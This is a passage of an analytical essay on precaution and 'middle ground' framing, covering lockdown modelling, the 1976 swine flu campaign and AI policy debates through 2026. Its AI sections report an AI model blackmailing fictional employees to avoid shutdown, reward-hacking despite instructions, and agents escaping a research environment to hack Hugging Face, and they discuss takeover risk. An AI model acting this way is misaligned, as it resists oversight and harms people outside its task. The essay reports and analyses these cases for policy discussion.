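The Inquiry's most quoted finding is that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July 2020, by 48 percent, or about 23,000. It comes from 2021 modelling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. The executive summary says modelling "has established" this, while the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) says modelling "shows" it.

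In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* objected to the first of these phrases. No model can establish what would have happened if March had gone differently. In the Inquiry's reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah conceded that the wording was too definite, but noted that the regulator hadn't questioned the Inquiry's conclusions. The main report had used the more careful words "estimated" and "could have".

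Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two researchers at Oxford, go further. On the day the report came out, they called it thorough but too willing to accept premises at face value, in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025). The journalist Lucy Johnston sets out their case against the 23,000 figure in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (2026). The model depends on assumptions about how fast the virus was spreading and how people would have reacted to an earlier order. Many people had already cut their travel and social contact before 23 March, so it is hard to separate the effect of the law from that of their own caution. Some statisticians also doubt that a stay-at-home order was needed to reverse the wave.

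These are good reasons to distrust the precision of 23,000, but weaker reasons to think that a week made little difference. If infections had kept doubling every three to four days until the lockdown, starting a week earlier would have prevented 70 to 80 percent of them. The model's estimate of 48 percent is well below that, as we would expect if people were already being careful. A sceptic who thinks voluntary caution accounted for most of the fall in infections could still believe that earlier and clearer warnings would have saved many lives.

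The figure also covers only the first wave. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* points out that the report doesn't say Britain's overall toll of 227,000 would have been lower. Some people who escaped infection in April might have died the following winter, while others would have lived long enough to get a vaccine.

### When governments acted too soon or for too long

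In February 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and infected more than 200 others. Scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people got the vaccine that autumn. The epidemic never came, and doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Officials halted the campaign in December. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or several hundred in all.

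Ford's advisers had reasoned much as Alexander recommends. They saw a small chance of a vast loss and a cheap way to reduce it, and given what they knew in March, ordering the vaccine was probably right. Their mistake was deciding in March to vaccinate people in the autumn, whatever happened in between. By the end of the summer nobody had found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix. Some experts had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until an outbreak appeared. Flu might then have crossed the country faster than clinics could give the injections, but officials could have used what they learned over the summer.

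The British lockdowns raise a similar problem. Hallett says they undoubtedly saved lives but also halted ordinary childhood, delayed the diagnosis of other illnesses, harmed mental health and deepened inequality. None of the four UK governments had a plan for ending the first lockdown when they began it, and none adequately considered how closing schools would affect children. The Inquiry rejects the claim that locking down was wrong in principle. Critics such as the former Supreme Court judge Jonathan Sumption think governments relied too heavily on uncertain projections when they restricted liberty.

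A 10 percent chance of catastrophe is a good reason to cancel football matches for a few weeks while doctors study a virus, but not to close schools for months. By the summer of 2020 doctors knew that the virus was far more dangerous to old people than to children, so governments could no longer defend every restriction by saying how little they knew.

### Signs that people could see at the time

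A reader in 1968, 1976 or 2020 couldn't know which warning would come true. But several differences between the cases were visible then.

The clearest sign was whether the harm was already growing. By late January 2020, China had restricted the travel of tens of millions of people, and by early February, hospitals in Wuhan could test only the sickest patients. By the end of February, Italy was also in crisis. In 1976, by contrast, swine flu had not spread beyond one army base after months. The evidence on food in 1968 was mixed. India had just come through two terrible years, but its farmers were already planting new high-yield wheat, and the harvest in the spring that Ehrlich's book appeared was about a third larger than any before it. A careful reader would still have worried about famine, but with less certainty than Ehrlich.

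People also had very different amounts of time to respond. A population that doubles in 35 years gives farmers and plant breeders decades to react to rising prices, which is the process Simon described. Infections that double in four days grow more than a hundredfold in a month. Covid-19 deaths usually come weeks after infection, so a government that waits for deaths before acting faces an epidemic many times larger than it was when those people were infected. Waiting a year for better evidence would have done little harm in the debate over metals, but waiting three weeks in March 2020 was disastrous.

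Readers could also see how strong a claim each warning made. Ehrlich said that nothing could prevent mass starvation, so he needed overwhelming evidence. Piper claimed only that things might get much worse. The first steps she recommended were cheap, and a household that bought extra rice and beans could always eat them later. Cutting off food aid or sterilising people did irreversible harm, and should have required far stronger evidence than anyone had.

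By these standards, the 2014 Ebola warning also deserved a serious response. Cases were growing fast, the hardest-hit countries had few doctors, and early help could do the most good. Governments eventually sent money and medical teams to West Africa, and the projected million cases did not occur.

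## Artificial intelligence policy, 2023 to 2026

Most of the large forecasts about AI have years left to run, so readers can't yet check them against events as they can Ehrlich's, but they can check how people in the debate describe their own positions. Since 2023, when warnings of extinction reached the US Senate, a White House adviser, the head of an AI company, a legal scholar and a conservative think tank researcher have each claimed a moderate position, though their policies differ widely. Dario Amodei of Anthropic claims a middle position in his essays, but other essayists place him at one of the extremes.

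### Sacks and the "Goldilocks" situation

In August 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor and then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He called the situation "Goldilocks", after the girl in the story who wants porridge neither too hot nor too cold.

Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* quotes much of Sacks' evidence that one story had failed, in which a single AI starts improving itself and leaves every rival behind. He wrote that five American companies were competing hard, and that open-source models offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost. In his account, AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and people had to prompt them heavily and check what they produced. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* that Sacks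 also wrote that the leading models scored about the same on tests and kept "leapfrogging each other". He allowed that "this could change".

Sacks is still right about competition, since no company has left all its rivals behind. But by September 2026, Amodei (2026) was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic supports this. Sacks had treated rapid self-improvement and a single dominant model as parts of the same scenario, but self-improvement can speed up several companies at once.

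His claim about objectives has held up worst. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). People had set the original task, but according to Amodei the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to it and that nobody had asked them to attack. AI may still depend on people for its broad goals, but it now chooses some of its own targets while pursuing them.

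Sacks also declared a result very early. A 25 percent risk of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over 75 years, is about 0.4 percent a year. Someone who believed that estimate would still have expected a 99 percent chance of getting through any two years safely, so the absence of a catastrophe from 2023 to 2025 was almost no evidence against them. It did count against anyone who had expected a sudden takeover by then.

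In Fortune, Lichtenberg placed Sacks close to Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell, who had taken "a middle position" between Amodei and Jensen Huang. Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI developers use, had publicly disagreed. Sacks doesn't fit well in the middle of that dispute, because he called predictions of mass job loss overhyped. Lichtenberg also cited the "modal forecast" of Federal Reserve economists, which was a significant boost to productivity. A modal forecast is the single most likely outcome, so people can share it whether they put the chance of mass unemployment at 1 percent or 20 percent.

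The policy that Sacks defended was not moderate either. At Davos in January 2026, he warned of a "fit of pessimism" and said that 1,200 different state AI laws could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). The administration had already removed many federal rules on AI research, and in December it had issued an order to weaken state ones. The Energy Department's climate report likewise paired a moderate description of the problem with a policy from one end of the debate. Conflicting state laws may well be a burden, but that burden has to be compared with the harm the laws might prevent, and the term "Goldilocks" gives no estimate of either.

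### Amodei between "can't happen" and "inevitable"

Five days after Sacks spoke at Davos, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called it a must-read, more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei asks readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means believing that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He adds in a footnote that prophecies of salvation and prophecies of doom are both unhelpful "for basically the same reasons".

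Amodei then considers "two opposite positions" on whether a very capable AI would try to seize power. The first holds that it can't happen, because companies train AI to do what people ask, and nobody worries about a robot vacuum cleaner murdering people. He answers with experiments. In one, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sometimes blackmailed fictional employees when told that they were going to shut it down. In another, researchers told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. It cheated anyway, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and then behaved destructively in other ways.

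The second position is that training will inevitably produce an AI that seeks power, because power helps with almost any goal. Amodei says this "mistakes a vague conceptual argument" for "definitive proof". He thinks it assumes an AI that single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text.

He settles on what he calls a "more moderate and more robust version" of the pessimists' view. AI models behave strangely for many reasons, and some of that behaviour will be persistent, coherent and destructive. As models become more capable, the destruction could become large enough to threaten humanity. The argument does not depend on a particular story about how this would happen, or on a claim that it definitely will.

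This is a reasonable argument, and most of it rests on evidence. But its two extremes are probabilities of 0 and 100 percent, so every other probability counts as the middle. Someone who thinks an AI takeover has a one-in-a-million chance can claim Amodei's middle position, and so can someone who thinks it has a 95 percent chance. The essay doesn't say where in that range he stands. In September 2025 he had put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 percent. That outcome is vaguer than extinction or permanent disempowerment, but 25 percent is also the median estimate AI safety leaders gave for those, and few people would call these leaders moderates.

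The policy in the essay is milder than that number suggests. Amodei wants "limited rules while we learn" whether the evidence supports stronger ones, beginning with laws that make companies disclose their safety practices. He gives several reasons:

- Regulation can destroy economic value, and it coerces people who doubt the risks and may be right.
- Rules for a fast-changing technology often miss their target or make the problem worse.
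- Extreme demands produce a backlash, as he thinks they did after 2023.
- Stopping AI or even substantially slowing it is "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and authoritarian countries would carry on.

The first two reasons are arguments for waiting to learn more, and they work only if the evidence arrives in time. Amodei thought AI more capable than any Nobel Prize winner might be one or two years away, which would leave little time to gather evidence, draft a law and pass it. The third reason is a prediction about politics. It may be correct, but the danger could justify stronger measures than people will accept.

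### The pessimists' reply

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes much of Amodei's essay but objects to how it treats people more worried than Amodei. He calls this treatment "asymmetric bothsidesism". He means that Amodei presents himself as standing between two sides but is harder on the pessimists, who in Mowshowitz's view have much the better case. He also points to a summary on X, with three million views, that cast Amodei as the reasonable man between two extremes.

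A detail in the footnotes supports the complaint about unequal treatment. Amodei names Yann LeCun as a holder of the first position to show that it isn't a straw man, but he attributes the second only to "many who adopt the doomerism", so readers can't check whether he described it correctly. Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says this lets Amodei discredit his critics while keeping plausible deniability.

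Yudkowsky says that Amodei has misdescribed the pessimists' argument. Pessimists often use the example of a superintelligence that wants only paperclips because it is simple to explain, but one that wanted a hundred different things would have the same reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. If so, finding that Claude has many humanlike motives doesn't answer the argument, though it may still matter if those motives include concern for people or respect for limits.

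Amodei is partly right about his opponents. The title of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sounds as certain as the position he describes, though the book restricts the claim to AI built with anything like present methods. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Mowshowitz's review, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, argues that an AI with complex goals could still behave as single-mindedly as Amodei describes. The commenter thinks Amodei's main error was to call this a "hidden assumption" when pessimists had argued for it at length.

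Amodei argues from evidence when he shows that AI can misbehave, and his doubts about long theoretical arguments are fair. But he relies on how extreme a view seems when he uses words like "quasi-religious" and "science fiction", which describe how it sounds. Mowshowitz does some of this too when he mocks Amodei for opening with a quotation from a science fiction film. Mowshowitz also says that the backlash after 2023 came mainly from a coordinated effort by economic interests, but neither man gives much evidence about its cause.

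### Two other versions of the middle

In February 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, republished an essay by Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas. In *The AI Future*, Frazier (2026) asks readers to ignore "doomers and excessive dreamers" and prepare for decades of adjustment. He wants pilot programmes, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and officials who can admit that a policy failed.

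These are sensible proposals for problems that emerge gradually, such as how courts should treat AI-generated evidence. They help much less with irreversible harm, because no one will be around to review the policy afterwards. Frazier forecasts the same slow change as Narayanan and Kapoor but offers no comparable account of how technology spreads.

Frazier's examples of extremes are also milder than his subtitle, *Between Certain Doom and Endless Prosperity*, suggests. One is Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission and thought an AI catastrophe unlikely, putting the probability at about 15 percent. Another is Amodei, who appears on both sides for predicting mass job losses and cures for most cancers. Frazier calls this "perhaps" paradoxical, but a technology powerful enough to do one could easily do the other.

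Samuel Hammond, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, offered a conservative version on a talk show later in the year. Blaze Media (2026) presented it as a pragmatic course between utopian and apocalyptic views, but Hammond himself described different extremes. He sees America on a "knife edge between a Chinese-style panopticon or some kind of anarchy", and he wants a state strong enough to enforce rights but bound by the rule of law.

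Hammond's middle is closer to Aristotle's mean between excess and deficiency than to a newspaper editor's balance between opposing views. State power comes in degrees, and too much or too little of it can ruin a country. This middle is also a knife edge, with danger on both sides, so favoring it doesn't imply that things will probably be fine. Someone who gave AI a 50 percent chance of killing everyone could fully agree with this position.

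| Who claims the middle | One extreme | The other extreme | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks, August 2025 to January 2026 | "Doomers" | None named | Few rules, and fewer state laws |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI can't seek power | AI will inevitably seek power | Disclosure laws and export controls on chips |
| Frazier, February 2026 | "Doomers" | "Excessive dreamers" | Pilot schemes and laws that expire |
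| Hammond, 2026 | Total surveillance | Anarchy | A strong state under the rule of law |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Not building AI | Building it too fast | A slower pace, with outside evaluators |

Averaging these positions would make no sense, because they answer different questions. Only the last column contains things a legislature could vote on.

### From limited rules to a slower pace

Amodei's own middle position changed considerably in eight months. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "the risks are clearly here" and that disclosure was no longer enough. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed security experts that spring. He now wanted the government to regulate the most advanced models like aircraft, with mandatory third-party testing and the power to block a release.

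He also explained why Anthropic and other safety advocates had asked for so little before. He wrote of disclosure laws and similar measures: "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." This is the clearest sign that the earlier middle position was partly a judgement about politics. Readers of the January essay could easily have missed that, because it presented limited rules as the most constructive thing to ask for.

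In the same month, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause development, and co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with no brake pedal, as Quartz (2026) reported. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

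The argument with Sacks continued in August. Amodei wrote on X that Silicon Valley libertarians think all regulation slows technology and protects big companies, while people elsewhere think it restrains big companies and helps ordinary people. He thought both views were too simple because a regulation's effect depends on its contents. He made better use of the middle position here than in January, because he directed readers to the details. For example, he pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic supported exempt smaller companies. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, replied that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues.

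In September, Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He said Anthropic had always sought "a middle way" between not building AI, which would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, and building it recklessly fast. He wanted companies to slow down now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

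His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting training. Other major developers backed the call, as White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

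Amodei can fairly say that he kept his promise. He wrote in the January essay that stronger evidence should lead to stronger rules, and he named the new evidence. He still thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause was wrong. He argues that the extra time would have been wasted because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. This objection uses Fisher's condition for the value of waiting, and it is much better than calling the proposal extreme.

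Amodei's January claim that substantial slowing was untenable is harder to defend. He based it on competition between companies and countries, and neither faster progress nor a cyberattack makes China more willing to cooperate. In January he had allowed for a "slight moderation" while export controls held authoritarian countries back, and the September plan partly extends that idea. But by September he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies might coordinate to gain that time. Pessimists had been saying that coordination was hard but worth attempting, and in January Amodei had given readers the impression that this was unrealistic. Readers who had adopted his January policy because it sounded moderate had no way to know when to abandon it.

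### California's two bills

The first big legislative fight over these risks came in 2024, before any of the essays above. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire auditors, and be able to shut a model down completely (the "kill switch" requirement). The state could have sued companies whose negligence led to disaster.

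Both sides tried to use the bill's position between the two extremes as an argument. Wiener called it a light-touch measure that mostly wrote companies' existing promises into law. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called it well-intentioned but ill informed, and several large AI companies said it would drive innovation out of the state. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Mowshowitz still complains that the company used its argument for narrow, careful rules against a bill that was already narrow.

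Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and said smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Someone who wanted stricter rules overall could make the same objection. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report recommended more disclosure by AI companies.

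A year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's narrower successor bill, SB 53, and said it balanced public safety with the industry's growth. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from its main duties. SB 53 omits the vetoed bill's kill switch and compulsory audits. Two further AI bills that Newsom signed in 2026 also lack a kill switch, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, although one sets up a register of AI auditors.

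SB 53 lies between SB 1047 and no law, but it works mainly by gathering information rather than by providing half of SB 1047's protection. The incident reports and published safety plans it requires help the state learn how large the danger is, which is useful even if the danger turns out to be small. The law does little by itself to stop a disaster, so its value depends on whether legislators act on what they learn.

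### The contest in Congress

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have created federal safety duties for leading AI developers and overridden some state laws. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. Obernolte's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, quoted Representative Erin Houchin as saying that the draft "strikes the right balance between innovation and consumer protection".

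Under this bargain, companies would accept federal duties in return for a single set of rules, and safety advocates would give up state laws in return for national coverage. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but still "net-negative as written", meaning worse than no bill. A compromise can be the best proposal so far and still take away more than it adds. The draft's main duties largely copied those in recent state laws, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows, so companies already subject to those laws would have had few new obligations, while states would have lost much of their power to add stricter ones.

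Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Obernolte said that regulation had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In September the bill was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By then a separate Senate effort by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune looked like the only one with a chance before 2027, according to sources in Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026).

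On October 16 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress. It was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two main ways, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The bill sets no standards for the evaluators who check AI models, and it makes a dangerous model very hard to block. It also falls short of what Amodei had asked for in June:

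| | Amodei's June essay | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | A government agency, or private groups that the government authorises and inspects | Private groups that register and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The government, guided by outside evaluations | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| Weight of expert judgement | Blocking depends on the evaluators' assessment | The court decides "without deference" to the evaluators or the department |

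Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it would require a court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model in use. This is like counting the cost C in the threshold rule for precautions but leaving out the loss L.

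The conditions for blocking a model are badly suited to tail risks. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the danger must be foreseeable and imminent, and must involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A 95 percent chance of losing $2 billion next week has an expected loss of $1.9 billion. A 2 percent chance of losing $1 trillion at some point this year has an expected loss of $20 billion, more than ten times as much, but a judge would find it much easier to call the first danger imminent.

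Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved. In June the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to one of the company's models, and a government could use its power to block dangerous models to punish companies it dislikes. Hashim adds that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including on company security and the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into law.

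Mowshowitz replied that such a draft still works as an anchor. Anthropic has long had a reputation as the most safety-minded of the leading AI companies, which the leak forced it to defend, as Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. A legislator looking for the midpoint between the industry and its critics might take Anthropic's request as the strictest rule that any company would accept. If Anthropic asks for less, that midpoint moves towards weaker rules.

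### Whether the framing changed any law

All this is good evidence that people use the framing, but not that the framing changed a result. SB 53 could have come out narrower than SB 1047 even if nobody in Sacramento believed that the truth lies in the middle. Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his first bill, and bargaining under those conditions usually produces a weaker bill. Company lobbying and the experts' report are other plausible causes.

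Events seem to have influenced Congress more than descriptions of the middle ground did. Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to the announcement of Mythos in April. Gold reports that lawmakers paid attention in September after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That warning was far from moderate, and it apparently gave a bipartisan bill more momentum. Criticism had its clearest effect on Anthropic, which agreed to rewrite part of its draft after safety advocates attacked it.

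Showing that the framing changed a vote would require more direct evidence, such as interviews with legislative staff or an experiment in which officials read the same bill described either as a compromise or as one side's proposal. The statements by Sacks, Amodei, Newsom and the sponsors in Congress aren't enough, because politicians often call a bill balanced after deciding to support it for other reasons.

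The October leak comes closest to a natural test. It introduced a weaker option that made the FRONTIER Act look stricter by comparison. If legislators choose bills the way Simonson's students chose calculators, this should have reduced support for the Act. Counting its supporters before and after October 16 would be a first step in checking this, but the leak also angered safety advocates, who may have rallied behind the Act for that reason.
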